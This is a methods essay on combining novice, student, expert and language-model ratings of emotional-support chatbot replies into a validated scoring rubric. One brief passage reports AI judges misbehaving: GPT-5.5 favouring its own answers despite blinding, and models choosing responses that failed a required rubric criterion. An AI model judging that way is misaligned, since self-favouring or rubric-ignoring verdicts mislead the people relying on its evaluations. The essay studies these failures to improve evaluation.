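The calculation depends on there being a single answer key, so Romney and colleagues check for one. If there is only one, a single number for each rater should explain how much every pair of raters agrees. They test this with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns, or factors, in a table of correlations. The first factor should account for several times as much variance as the second, and no rater should have a negative value on the first factor.

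In the Guatemalan town, 24 people sorted 27 diseases into contagious and non-contagious ones. The first factor accounted for 69% of the variance and the second for 8%, so they evidently shared a belief about contagion. They didn't share a belief about whether a disease calls for a "hot" or a "cold" remedy. For that question, the two factors accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people who answered had negative values. The remaining 12 also failed the check when those 11 were dropped. A majority vote would still have produced a key for hot and cold remedies, with no sign that the key was meaningless.

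If the data pass, few raters are needed. When the average competence is 0.7, nine raters can settle at least 95% of yes-or-no questions with 99% confidence. Each rater is right 85% of the time, so a six-to-three split gives odds of about 180 to 1 that the majority is right. At least six of the nine will be right about 97% of the time. When the average competence is 0.5, meeting the same standard takes 23 raters.

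The company's novices would probably fall short of even that. For yes-or-no questions, the average correlation between two raters is roughly the square of their average competence, so a correlation of 0.15 implies a competence of about 0.39. Romney and colleagues warn that the theory's assumptions probably fail if the average correlation is much below 0.3. The average correlation was 0.69 for contagion, 0.30 for general knowledge and 0.13 for hot and cold remedies. The students, with an assumed reliability of 0.30, would just meet the 0.3 guideline.

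The same reasoning works for scores from 1 to 7 if we use correlations between raters in place of corrected agreement. The gain from weighting is often small, though. Suppose half the novices correlate 0.5 with the standard, the other half correlate 0.2, and they share no errors. An equally weighted average of all 30 novices' scores correlates 0.90 with the standard. The best weights, which count each good novice about three times as much as each poor one, raise this to 0.92. The company could get the same improvement without estimating weights by hiring nine more novices of the same mixed quality.

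### A table of errors for each rater

A single competence figure can't show that a rater makes one kind of mistake more often than another. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed this problem for patients' medical records, where several observers may record the same fact differently and nobody knows the truth. Their method gives each observer a table of error rates. For each possible true answer, the table gives the probability of each answer the observer might record.

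For example, a generous novice might call 95% of the supportive replies supportive, but also 60% of the unsupportive ones. Her yes multiplies the odds that a reply is supportive by about 0.95/0.60 = 1.6, while her no multiplies the odds that it is unsupportive by 0.40/0.05 = 8. The simplest form of cultural consensus theory would give both answers the same weight, and so lose most of the information in her ratings.

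A computer can fill in the tables without an answer key by alternating between two steps, according to the software documentation of Toloka, a company that runs crowd-rating projects. One step uses the current error tables to estimate how likely each answer is to be true. The other uses those probabilities to estimate new error tables. The computer can start from the raters' votes and repeat the steps until the numbers stop changing.

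These tables need a lot of data. On a seven-point scale, each rater's table has 42 probabilities to estimate, or 1,260 for the 30 novices. If only 10 of the 1,000 replies deserve a 1, each novice's error rates for that level rest on 10 ratings. The basic method also ignores the order of the scores, so it estimates each error rate separately, even though a rater who scores 4s as 5s probably also scores 5s as 6s. The company could merge the seven levels into poor, adequate and good, which would leave six probabilities per rater.

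The other limitation is that the method assumes raters make their errors independently, and more data won't fix this. Suppose most novices approve of a soothing reply to the man who has hinted that he may harm himself. The computer starts from the majority's view, so it records an error for each novice who objected and gives their objections less weight in the next round.

### Weights that reward conformity

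Cultural consensus theory has the same weakness, because it also measures how well a rater agrees with the others. This is usually harmless for anthropologists, who want to know what a group believes, because someone who conforms to the group's beliefs knows them. But the company wants to know what counsellors think, and a rater can agree with the other raters without knowing that.

Weights based on estimated competence can favor the worse raters. Suppose 25 of the 30 novices correlate 0.3 with the expert standard and 0.5 with a shared taste for warm openings. The other five correlate 0.6 with the standard and don't care about openings. Any two of the 25 then correlate 0.34 with each other, any two of the five correlate 0.36, and a member of one group correlates only 0.18 with a member of the other. Fitting a single factor to these correlations gives the 25 an estimated competence of 0.58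 and the five 0.35, when the true values are 0.3 and 0.6.

| How the company combines the 30 novices | Correlation with the expert standard |
|---|---|
| Everyone counts equally | 0.62 |
| Weights based on estimated competence | 0.56 |
| Only the five who ignore warm openings | 0.86 |

The novices would pass the one-factor check, because they all have positive values on the first factor, which accounts for at least five times as much variance as the second. The check can detect two camps of similar size, as it may have done with hot and cold remedies, but it can miss a small group of better judges. If all 30 novices shared the taste equally, there would be no second factor.

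A cruder form of the problem arises when people's scores depend on giving the most common answer. *Bias in Consensus Scoring, with Examples from Ability Emotional Intelligence Tests* (Barchard and Russell, 2006) compares two ways of scoring tests that have no answer key. Mode scoring gives a person one point for choosing the group's most common answer and nothing for any other. Proportion scoring gives a person the share of the group that chose the same answer. If 60% of people think a face looks sad and 20% think it looks scared, "sad" earns 1 point under mode scoring and 0.6 under proportion scoring, while "scared" earns 0 and 0.2.

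Barchard and Russell show that mode scoring penalises any small group whose commonest answer differs from that of the majority. They point out that the result is absurd when the small group consists of experts. Say that a company wants to find its best raters among 90 novices and 10 counsellors, and asks all of them to score a soothing reply that misses a warning sign:

| | Gave a 6 | Gave a 4 | Gave a 2 | Average under mode scoring | Average under proportion scoring |
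|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 novices | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 10 counsellors | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.10 | 0.28 |

The most common score overall is 6, so mode scoring rates the novices five times as high as the counsellors. The gap is much smaller under proportion scoring, because a counsellor who gives the reply a 2 still gets some credit when some novices also gave it a 2.

Barchard and Russell conclude that proportion scoring is usually fair to small groups, except where nearly everyone in one group disagrees with nearly everyone in the other. They note that a group can sometimes score higher on another group's key than on its own. This conclusion seems too generous. Let *S* be the chance that two members of the same group give the same answer, and suppose it is equal for both groups. Let *C* be that chance for members of different groups, and *w* the larger group's share of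 the raters. The larger group's average score then exceeds the smaller group's by

(2*w* − 1)(*S* − *C*)

*C* can't be greater than *S*, so the larger group scores higher unless both groups' answers have the same distribution. The smaller group can catch up only if its members agree with each other more than the larger group's members do, and in the example the counsellors did but still scored lower.

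The company can avoid the problem by judging its raters against the counsellors instead of against one another, but the counsellors have time to rate only 50 replies. If a novice's ratings would correlate 0.35 with the counsellors' averages over very many replies, the correlation on 50 replies could easily be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.57. Fifty replies are therefore enough to drop a rater who seems to be guessing, but not to rank 30 people. They are more useful for comparing the students' average with the novices' average, since averages are less noisy than one person's ratings and there are only two to compare.

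### Answers that are more popular than people expect

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to find knowledgeable minorities without experts. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and the method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

A standard example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is the state's best-known city, but the capital is Harrisburg. According to PsyPost, almost everyone expects others to answer yes, including those who know better. Fewer people say yes than predicted, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer. The method works because people who know the right answer often also know the common mistake, while people who make the mistake rarely suspect they are wrong.

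The company could use this method for the reply to the man who has hinted at self-harm. Suppose it asks 30 people whether the reply is safe, and 20 say yes and 10 say no. Those who say yes expect 90% of the others to agree. Those who say no noticed the hint, but they expect 75% of people to miss it and say yes. On average, the raters predict 85% yes and 15% no, but the actual votes are 67% yes and 33% no. The method picks "no" because it got more votes than predicted.

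According to MIT, where Prelec works, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote on questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices, and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by people's confidence. These gains are useful, but most of the errors remained. Prelec and colleagues suggest that panels could use the method to judge artistic merit, where there is no right answer to check it against.

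The method is harder to apply to a scale from 1 to 7. For every reply, each rater would have to predict how often people give each of the seven scores. With 30 raters, a single vote is 3.3% of the total. If raters predict that 1% will give a reply a 1, and one careless rater does so, that score is over three times as popular as predicted. If the company compares votes with predictions as a ratio, the 1 could win even though nobody would defend it.

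Scores can also differ for reasons other than knowledge. If a strict rater gives a 4 and correctly predicts that most people will give a 5, she knows she is strict but hasn't seen anything the others missed. The method suits yes-or-no questions better, such as whether a reply overlooks a danger or gives advice the person didn't ask for.

It also needs some people who know the answer. If none of the 30 novices notices the hint, they will all say the reply is safe and expect the others to say so too. Adding the counselling students would help even if heavily outnumbered, since their training may teach them both what to look for and what most people overlook.

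### Language models as raters

A language model is another, much cheaper kind of non-expert rater. It can score all 1,000 replies in minutes, and boredom doesn't affect its scores. In the study of empathic conversations, a model given a long guide and scored examples agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another, but other results are less encouraging.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI assistants support people's control over their own lives, for example by asking clarifying questions or by leaving important decisions to the user. OpenAI's model o3 scored the assistants' responses by deducting points for faults on a list. Crowd workers (468 in total) did the same for 900 of the responses, giving each response an average of 5.2 ratings. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.58 between o3 and the crowd's average score, but only 0.32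 between one crowd worker and the average of the others.

The model was therefore better than a typical crowd worker at predicting the crowd's ratings. We can roughly estimate how much better by treating alpha as a correlation. The 0.32 implies a correlation of about 0.20 between two crowd workers, which gives an average of 5.2 ratings a reliability of about 0.57. Correcting for the crowd's random error raises o3's figure to about 0.58/√0.57 = 0.77. Sturgeon and colleagues used four models as judges, and alpha between pairs of them was similar, at 0.72 to 0.80.

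This suggests that o3 is a good substitute for a crowd, but it is weak evidence about whether o3 can replace experts. If the crowd's common view contains shared errors, a model could reach 0.77 partly by making the same ones. Sturgeon and colleagues don't treat the crowd's view as the truth. They tended to side with o3 when it disagreed with the crowd, but they had written the instructions o3 followed. They recommend that future studies use specialists, such as teachers to judge whether a response encourages learning.

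Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, compared language models with specialists as raters. They had 149 US physicians compare pairs of AI answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. The answers came from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool. Each physician judged questions in their own specialty, without knowing which system had written which answer. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the same pairs.

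Feng and colleagues ranked the four systems on five qualities, including accuracy and clinical usefulness, and measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau. This is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four systems make six pairs, so the five qualities give 30 pairs in all. If there were no ties, the published averages correspond to these counts:

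| Judge | Average tau with the physicians | Pairs in the physicians' order, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 |
| Panel of models | −0.067 | 14 |

Random rankings would get about 15 pairs right, so the panel did no better than chance. It also did worse than two of the three individual judges. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, particularly on accuracy and usefulness, whereas the physicians ranked them last on every quality. The models gave more lopsided verdicts than the physicians, and a biased judge with lopsided verdicts can dominate a panel's average.

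The panel's figure makes the model judges look worse than they were. Their top choice generally matched the physicians'. Some of the other systems were nearly tied, so their order could easily have come out differently. Claude and Gemini, for example, were only 0.6 percentage points apart on the physicians' main measure of accuracy. The judges also had a plain prompt and very little time to reason, so a company that gave them a guide and examples might get better results.

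The physicians' verdicts also call for caution. OpenEvidence, which ranked first on every quality, collected the data and paid the physicians. Feng and colleagues have no affiliation with it, however, and analysed the results without knowing which system was which. Only 1.2% of the physicians OpenEvidence contacted completed the survey. The models agreed with the physicians most about completeness, where both tended to prefer longer answers. Agreement between a model and experts can therefore come from a shared habit, as it can between two novices.

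### Why models' errors may also be shared

A panel of models improves on a single model only to the extent that its members make different mistakes, and there are several reasons to expect their mistakes to be similar. Developers train their models on much of the same public text. Many then adjust them using ratings from non-specialists, which could teach different models to favor polish. Some developers also train models on the outputs of other models. And if a company gives every model the same rubric, an ambiguous phrase in it may lead them all to the same mistake.

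If the errors of any two models correlate 0.6, a panel of three has the same error variance as 1.4 independent judges, and a larger panel can never match more than 1.7. Running one model many times helps even less, because a second run mostly repeats the first. When Sturgeon and colleagues reworded the introduction to their scoring instructions, alpha between the versions' scores was 0.91.

The company can use the 50 replies that counsellors marked to find out whether two models share errors. For each model, it subtracts a counsellor's scores from the model's scores, then checks whether the two sets of differences are correlated. It should use a different counsellor for each model, because a shared counsellor's mistakes would appear in both sets and make the models' errors look more alike than they are.

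It should also avoid judges from the developer whose model wrote the replies, since GPT-5.5 still favored its own answers even though Feng and colleagues had hidden the systems' names.

Weighting raters by their agreement with one another is especially risky when language models are among the raters. If three models correlate 0.75 with one another, those correlations alone give each an estimated competence of about √0.75 = 0.87, far above any novice. The estimate would be the same even if the models agreed only because their training was similar. A safer approach is to average the models' scores, count the result as one rater, and set its weight by how well it matches the counsellors' ratings.

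## Turning ratings into a written rubric

Once the company has combined its raters' scores, each of the 1,000 replies has a target score, but the replies the chatbot writes next month won't have one. The company can score those with a rubric if it can work out from the ratings why some replies scored higher than others.

It may seem simpler to have a language model write the rubric without any ratings. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, tested how well this works. Their benchmark contains 1,147 pairs of AI responses and records which response people preferred. They chose pairs that are easy to get wrong, such as those where the worse response is much longer or sounds more confident. For each request, two annotators who hadn't seen the responses independently listed yes-or-no criteria, and a senior reviewer kept the ones they agreed on. The benchmark measures how often a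 language model picks the preferred response with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself, and with the human rubric:

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |

Guessing would score 50%. The seven models tested this way scored 22 to 28 points higher with the human rubrics than with their own. Zhang and colleagues also found that five ways of generating rubrics recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and that more than half of the generated criteria matched no human one. In one case, a person asked what "120000 for 30 year" would come to in savings, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the response to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured a response that had assumed 3%.

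The benchmark consists of misleading pairs, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary ones. Newer models may also write better rubrics. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no criteria may not suit highly subjective work such as creative writing. Still, the results are a good reason to learn the criteria from people's judgements.

### From scores to candidate criteria

The company should first set aside 200 replies for testing. Replies to the same message should all go either in the test set or outside it, or the test will be too easy.

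It picks anchor outputs from the other 800, choosing replies that span the range of scores and that the raters closely agreed on. The average of 30 people's ratings is seldom near 1 or 7, so it may have to write some very bad and very good replies and have the raters score them too.

The next step is to compare high- and low-scoring replies to the same message. Suppose a man writes that his daughter has left home after eighteen years and the house feels empty. One reply, averaging 5.4, is "Eighteen years, and now it's quiet. What do you miss most?" Another, averaging 3.6, is "What a great chance to take up a hobby! Try a gym or an evening class." The first reply acknowledges what he feels, uses a detail he gave, asks a question, gives no advice and has no exclamation mark. All of these features go on the list of candidate criteria, because nobody knows yet which of them mattered to the raters.

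Pairs with closer scores can reveal finer criteria. But with the variance components assumed earlier for 30 novices, the difference between two replies' averages has a standard error of 0.34 points, so a gap of less than about 0.7 may be noise, with no real difference to explain.

Someone who hasn't seen the scores then marks all 800 replies on each candidate criterion. A language model can do this cheaply if the company checks some of its marks against a person's.

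### Fitting the weights

Suppose the list has only two criteria. The 800 replies fall into four groups:

| Names the feeling | Holds back advice | Replies | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 300 | 4.0 |
| Yes | No | 100 | 4.6 |
| No | Yes | 100 | 4.3 |
| Yes | Yes | 300 | 4.9 |

The 400 replies that hold back advice average 4.75 and the other 400 average 4.15, but part of that 0.6-point gap comes from naming the feeling, which most replies that hold back advice also do. Between replies that differ on only one of these two criteria, holding back advice adds 0.3 points and naming the feeling adds 0.6. Linear regression makes this kind of comparison for any number of criteria at once. Rescaled to add up to 1, these point values become weights of 0.67 for naming the feeling and 0.33 for holding back advice.

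Now suppose the two middle groups are empty, so that the chatbot always does both things or neither. The company knows only that the two together are worth 0.9 points. Weights of 0.6 and 0.3 fit the scores perfectly, but so do 0.9 and 0, or 0 and 0.9. More raters wouldn't show which weights are right, because no reply meets one criterion without the other. The choice matters once a new chatbot names feelings and then hands out instructions, because the three rubrics would score its replies differently.

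Even a near-overlap makes the weights less precise. If each middle group had 10 replies instead of 100, the standard error of each weight would rise from about 0.04 to 0.10, and the true value of the 0.3 weight for holding back advice could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. To create the missing kinds of reply, the company could take 50 replies that do both things, add a sentence of advice to the start of each, and have the raters score the new versions.

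### Testing, pruning and describing the levels

The company then uses the rubric to predict the scores of the 200 replies it set aside. In this example, the predictions would correlate about 0.66 with the novices' averages. Even predictions that perfectly captured the novices' taste would reach only 0.92, because the averages contain random error. The gap between 0.66 and 0.92 means the novices responded to something the two criteria don't cover, so contrasting more pairs is worthwhile.

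With a longer list, the company can drop any criterion that doesn't improve these predictions, duplicates another or gets different marks from different people. A criterion about length may remain, since novices may well like long replies. The company can leave it out of the finished rubric, which is an advantage of a written key over a set of scores. But it should keep length in the regression while fitting the other weights. Otherwise the weights on criteria that correlate with length will partly reflect the novices' preference for long replies.

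The last step is to turn each yes-or-no criterion into levels. For example, a reply can name the person's feeling with only a stock phrase, such as "that sounds hard", or tie the feeling to details the person gave. Suppose that, other things being equal, the stock phrase adds 0.5 points to the rating and the specific version adds 0.7, compared with a reply that doesn't name the feeling. If not naming the feeling scores 1 and the specific version scores 7, the stock phrase should score about 5, though someone writing the levels from intuition might have given it a 4. The company can then illustrate each level with an anchor output.

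### What recent methods learned, and from whom

Several research groups have automated parts of this procedure. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes training a language model to write a weighted rubric for each research question, using human preferences. Sixteen annotators, each with at least a master's degree, compared 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports, with three annotators per pair. During training, the model gained a point if the preferred report scored higher under its rubric and lost a point if it didn't. Smaller parts of the reward depended on the rubric's format and on another model's rating of it.

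On new pairs, the best version agreed with the annotators 65.7% of the time, compared with 60.8% for rubrics that GPT-5 wrote without such training. Any two annotators agreed with each other 71.4% of the time, which Lv and colleagues treat as a practical ceiling. A rubric that perfectly captured the group's preferences could exceed it, because the labels were majority votes, which are less noisy than one person's choice. The only human-written rubric they tested was a general one for all questions, and it did no better than guessing, at 48.8%. They didn't compare their rubrics with ones experts had written for each question.

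Comments contain more information than a choice between two outputs, because they point to a particular fault. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) had a language model draft a rubric from reviewers' margin comments. The model then used the rubric to predict what a reviewer would write about a passage, compared its prediction with the real comment, and revised the criteria that had led to wrong predictions. The same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also scored the predictions from 0 to 10 for how well they matched the real comments. On the two tasks with human comments, the learned rubric raised the average score from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays.

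A language model wrote the comments for the other seven tasks, using existing rubrics. For six of these tasks, Yoshida and colleagues compared the learned rubric with the reference rubric used to write the comments. Repeated revision raised coverage of the reference criteria by 1.17 points out of 10, while precision fell by 0.19. This shows that the method can recover criteria that commenters applied, but it is little evidence of how many of an expert's criteria appear in real comments. A company that asks its novices to underline faults could have them add a few words about each one and try the same method.

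*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to matching human-written rubrics. The method started from about 36,600 preferences in HelpSteer3, a public collection of human judgements, but one language model drafted all the criteria and marked the responses on them. For each pair of responses, the model proposed criteria that the preferred one met better. A second program learned how much weight to give each criterion and which criteria to use for each kind of request. Over three rounds, the model drafted new criteria from the pairs that the method still got wrong or only narrowly right.

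With these rubrics, a judge picked the preferred response on 82.8% of the RubricBench pairs. It scored 83.1% with the human rubrics and 59.0% with rubrics it wrote itself. Asking the drafting model what makes a good response, instead of what distinguishes the two responses, lowered the result to 73.5%. Giving the six chosen criteria equal weights lowered it to 64.3%. Using only the best criterion for each request gave 81.5%, so the other five probably outweighed it when all six counted equally.

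The learned rubrics may not be as good as this suggests. Some of the RubricBench pairs also come from HelpSteer3. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared long runs of text with the test, but both sets may still reflect the same annotators' habits. On three other benchmarks, the learned rubrics raised the judge's average accuracy only from 87.0% to 87.2%. One of the highest-weighted criteria was the formula for the probability of hitting exactly two shots, which is useless for nearly every other request and should have been pruned.

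Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) used no human preferences in *Rubricon*. A language model drafts five rubrics for a task, and the method keeps the one whose criteria best separate a stronger model's answers from a weaker model's. It then adds criteria for omissions and removes those that the weaker model meets clearly more often than the stronger one, or that an evasive answer could satisfy. They scored eight new responses per task with both these rubrics and expert-written ones, then correlated the two rankings. The average correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52 on four benchmarks. A typical correlation of 0.43 would mean that the two rubrics put roughly 65% of pairs of responses in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

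That was better than any other method tested, including the rubric writer from Lv and colleagues, which scored between 0.17 and 0.36 when given only the task. The comparison is somewhat unfair to their model, which was trained for research reports. On two of the benchmarks, *Rubricon* also used expert-written reasoning or example answers. Its central assumption is risky for emotional support, where a stronger model may write more polished replies that are no more comforting.

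### Criteria that ratings cannot reveal

All these methods can find a criterion only if it affected the judgements they learn from. Suppose a woman writes that her sister has stopped speaking to her, and the chatbot answers, "She sounds selfish. You deserve better." Many novices would just see loyalty in this answer, but a counsellor may mark it down because the chatbot has heard only one side and could make the quarrel worse.

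Suppose 120 of the 800 replies take sides like this, and counsellors would take 1.5 points off each while novices take off nothing. High- and low-scoring replies won't differ in how often they take sides, so nobody drafts a criterion against it. If someone adds one anyway, the regression gives it a weight near zero and the company prunes it. More novices would only make the company surer that the weight is zero. The 200 test replies won't expose the mistake either, because the same novices scored them. If the novices instead like loyalty, the rubric may even reward taking sides.

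Some methods build this limit in. *OpenRubrics* (2025) keeps a generated rubric only if it reproduces the recorded preference. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which deals with images, has a model explain each preference as a rubric, then revises or discards the rubric if it doesn't lead to the same choice. This check is a sensible guard against invented explanations, and it raised judges' agreement with people by 1.7 to 6.3 points. But it would reject the counsellors' criterion whenever novices preferred the reply that takes sides.

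The gaps in the rubrics that Sun and colleagues learned are consistent with this. Only 33 of their 1,024 criteria concerned safety, which they attribute to HelpSteer3 having too few pairs about refusing requests. The learned rubrics also trailed the human rubrics most on safety, with 83.8% accuracy against 92.5%. Of 159 criteria for code, 118 were about format, because the preferences often depended on how the code looked. No criterion covered whether the response had done the task. When someone wanted a personal statement polished, the learned rubric ranked a tidy list of suggestions above the polished statement. The learned and human rubrics had almost the same overall accuracy, yet on 27% of the pairs one was right and the other wrong.

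*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) proves that when developers train a model on rubric scores, missing criteria cause an error in each training step that is at most proportional to their total weight. A similar limit holds for the score of a single reply. If the missing criteria should carry 20% of the weight on a scale from 1 to 7, the score can be wrong by at most 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 points. But the company can't calculate this limit from the novices' ratings, because the ratings don't show how much weight the missing criteria should carry.

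### Adding what the ratings missed

Experts might be able to fill the gaps in a generated rubric quickly. Reading a draft takes a counsellor a few minutes, while writing one from nothing may take hours. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review generated rubrics and expect this to save a great deal of time, but they didn't measure the saving or test whether reviewers find what is missing.

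Judging the criteria on a page is easier than noticing a missing one. A counsellor who reads a draft of four sensible criteria may adjust the wording and approve the list without thinking to add one about taking sides. Psychologists call this pull towards a starting point "anchoring", a term unrelated to anchor outputs. The draft may even change what the counsellor considers important.

The company can reduce the risk by showing the counsellors replies before it shows them the rubric. It could pick 20 replies that score highly on the draft rubric, including some to people who may be in danger, and ask the counsellors what is wrong with each. At three minutes a reply, this takes one counsellor an hour. Any complaint that the draft doesn't cover is only a candidate criterion, because experts' stated criteria can be a poor guide to their own scores. *Rubricon* includes an automated version of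 this check, in which one model writes an answer that meets every criterion and another model, which hasn't seen the rubric, looks for what is missing.

The counsellors could also write some replies themselves. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, found that reference answers, which they used as a stand-in for expert guidance, helped a language model write better rubrics. They trained a small model on rubric scores and tested it against the physicians' criteria in HealthBench:

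| Source of the training rubrics | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Language model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Language model with reference answers | 35.9% |
| People | 34.8% |

The reference answers added about four points. The difference between the last two rows is too small to interpret, because Gunjal and colleagues report 37.2% elsewhere for what seems to be the same setup as the second row. A reference answer is also an incomplete standard. Tkachenko and colleagues noticed that the human-written answers in HealthBench don't score highly on its criteria.

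A counsellor's reply is useful to the company mainly for comparison with other replies. Comparing it with the reply that novices liked best can reveal criteria that no novice noticed. For example, a counsellor answering the woman with the silent sister would probably not call the sister selfish.

It is less clear how much is lost if non-experts write the criteria. Rezaei and colleagues collected rubrics from both non-experts and experts, averaging 10.4 criteria per request in the general set and 18.0 in the expert set. But the general set covers everyday requests and the expert set covers science and mathematics, so the longer lists may just reflect harder questions. Training on human-written rubrics instead of model-written ones raised scores by about two points in each set. Adding criteria that a model drew from differences between pairs of responses raised scores by about two more, so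 neither the experts nor the non-experts had thought of every useful criterion. The company could make a fairer comparison by having its students and its counsellors write criteria for the same ten messages.

Adding a missing criterion with a small weight may not be enough. In the rubric at the start, pointing to other help has a weight of 0.1. A reply might soothe a man who has hinted at self-harm without pointing him to other help. With a 1 on that criterion and a 7 on everything else, it would still score 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 1 = 6.4. Few of the 1,000 replies involve danger, so a regression would be unlikely to raise the weight much. The rubric needs a separate rule, such as a maximum score of 2 for any reply that overlooks a danger. Graders also need to apply the rule strictly. Zhang and colleagues found that language models given a correct human rubric sometimes wrote that a response failed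 a required criterion, then chose it anyway because it explained things better.

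## Checking the key against a small expert sample

A key can predict novices' scores very well and still be wrong about emotional support. To find out whether it is, the company has to compare the key's scores with the counsellors'. The three counsellors can score 50 replies each, for a total of 150 scores.

### Choosing the 50 replies

The simplest plan is to draw 50 of the 1,000 replies at random, since the results apply to the whole set, within sampling error. But a random sample may miss rare kinds of reply. If 30 of the 1,000 went to people who may be in danger, a random sample of 50 would include one or two of them on average, and none about one time in five.

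Stratified sampling avoids this. The company divides the replies into groups and draws a fixed number from each, such as 10 of the 30 that involve danger and 40 of the other 970. Each marked reply about danger then represents 3 replies, and each of the other marked replies represents about 24, so the company has to weight them by those numbers when it calculates an overall figure. With these 50 replies, that figure would be about as precise as one from 42 random replies, which is a small loss in exchange for ten cases that involve danger. In *LLJ Cards*, a checklist for people who use language models as judges, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) also ask whether the test set includes hard cases.

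Choosing replies by the key's own scores is riskier. Suppose the company wants clear cases, so it draws 25 replies from the top tenth of the key's scores and 25 from the bottom tenth. If the key correlates 0.60 with the counsellors' ratings over all 1,000 replies, it will correlate about 0.80 on these 50, because nearly anyone can tell a very good reply from a very bad one.

### Marking them blind, and more than once

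All three counsellors should mark the same 50 replies, rather than a different 50 each, because the company can then measure how closely they agree. It needs to know this to correct for their random error and to decide how much agreement to expect from a key. If one counsellor's marks have a reliability of 0.45, as before, and the key correlates 0.80 with the expert standard, both plans estimate that correlation with a standard error of about 0.09, because 150 replies with one mark each give more data but noisier scores.

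The counsellors should mark the replies without seeing the key's scores. Suppose a counsellor's marks would correlate 0.60 with the key. If she sees the key's scores and moves each mark halfway towards them, the correlation rises to 0.89 (assuming both sets of scores are equally spread out). The counsellors also should not know which chatbot wrote a reply, and they should not discuss the replies before marking them. Counsellors who confer will agree more closely with each other, which hides real differences of opinion and makes the key look worse by comparison.

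The experts can discuss their disagreements afterwards, as long as the company keeps the original marks. Goldfarb and colleagues have a senior expert settle each disagreement. When reasonable experts disagree deeply, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary. This gives every item one target score, but only the original marks show how much the experts agreed beforehand.

### Keeping the test separate from the building

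If the company has already used the counsellors' marks to choose between students and novices, to weight its language models or to find missing criteria, testing the finished key on the same replies will make it look too good. Suppose the company tries ten versions of the key, each of which would correlate 0.70 with the counsellors over the full set. On 50 replies, the highest of the ten correlations would average about 0.80 if chance affected each version independently. Versions of one key tend to do well on the same replies, so the real inflation would be smaller, but the company can't easily tell by how much.

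It is safer to divide the 50 replies before anyone looks at the marks, with perhaps 15 for building the key and 35 for testing it. Replies to the same message should go in the same set. Goldfarb and colleagues re-evaluate their automatic judge on expert-labelled examples after every change, so they need a separate test set to show that the judge hasn't merely learned those examples. Chehbouni and colleagues ask users to report whether they changed their criteria after tuning the judge, and what made them stop.

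Brown and colleagues have proposed another way to divide the work between crowds and experts. A crowd rates the large first pool of test items, and experts rate only the subset that may go into the final version. In the company's case, novices would rate all 1,000 replies and the counsellors would rate the likely anchors. This uses the experts' time where a mistake would do the most harm, because graders will compare every later reply with the anchors. The counsellors would also correct the rating of a soothing but dangerous reply that novices had given a 6.

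However, the counsellors would never see an excellent reply that novices had scored too low to make the shortlist. Their marks on the shortlist wouldn't test the rest of the key either, because the company picks anchors its raters agreed on closely, and those are probably the easy cases. The 15 building replies could be anchors chosen this way, but the other 35 should come from a random or stratified draw.

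### The expert agreement benchmark

Suppose the key correlates 0.63 with the counsellors' ratings. Whether that is good depends on how well a counsellor would have done in the key's place. To measure this with the expert agreement benchmark, the company leaves out one counsellor at a time and compares both the key and the left-out counsellor with the average of the other two.

With a single-counsellor reliability of 0.45, the left-out counsellor would correlate about 0.53 with the average of her two colleagues. A key that correlates 0.80 with the expert standard would correlate about 0.63 with that same average, so it would do better than she does. Comparing the key with the average of all three counsellors, but the counsellors with one another in pairs, would unfairly favour the key, because an average contains less random error than one person's marks.

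A key that beats this benchmark is better than one typical counsellor, whose ratings correlate √0.45 = 0.67 with the expert standard. The average of the three counsellors' ratings correlates 0.84 with it. A key that correlates 0.75 with it could therefore replace a single counsellor but would be worse than the panel.

### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test of whether a language model can replace human raters. The test needs at least three people who rate the same items, and usually 50 to 100 items. It can also check a key, which takes the model's place.

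1. Leave out one counsellor.
2. For each reply, measure how far the key's score is from the other two counsellors' scores, and how far the left-out counsellor's score is from them. The distance is the square root of the average squared gap.
3. Give the reply to whichever is closer. If they are equally close, both get it.
4. Calculate the share of replies that each of them won, and test whether the key's share is greater than the counsellor's share minus a cost allowance.
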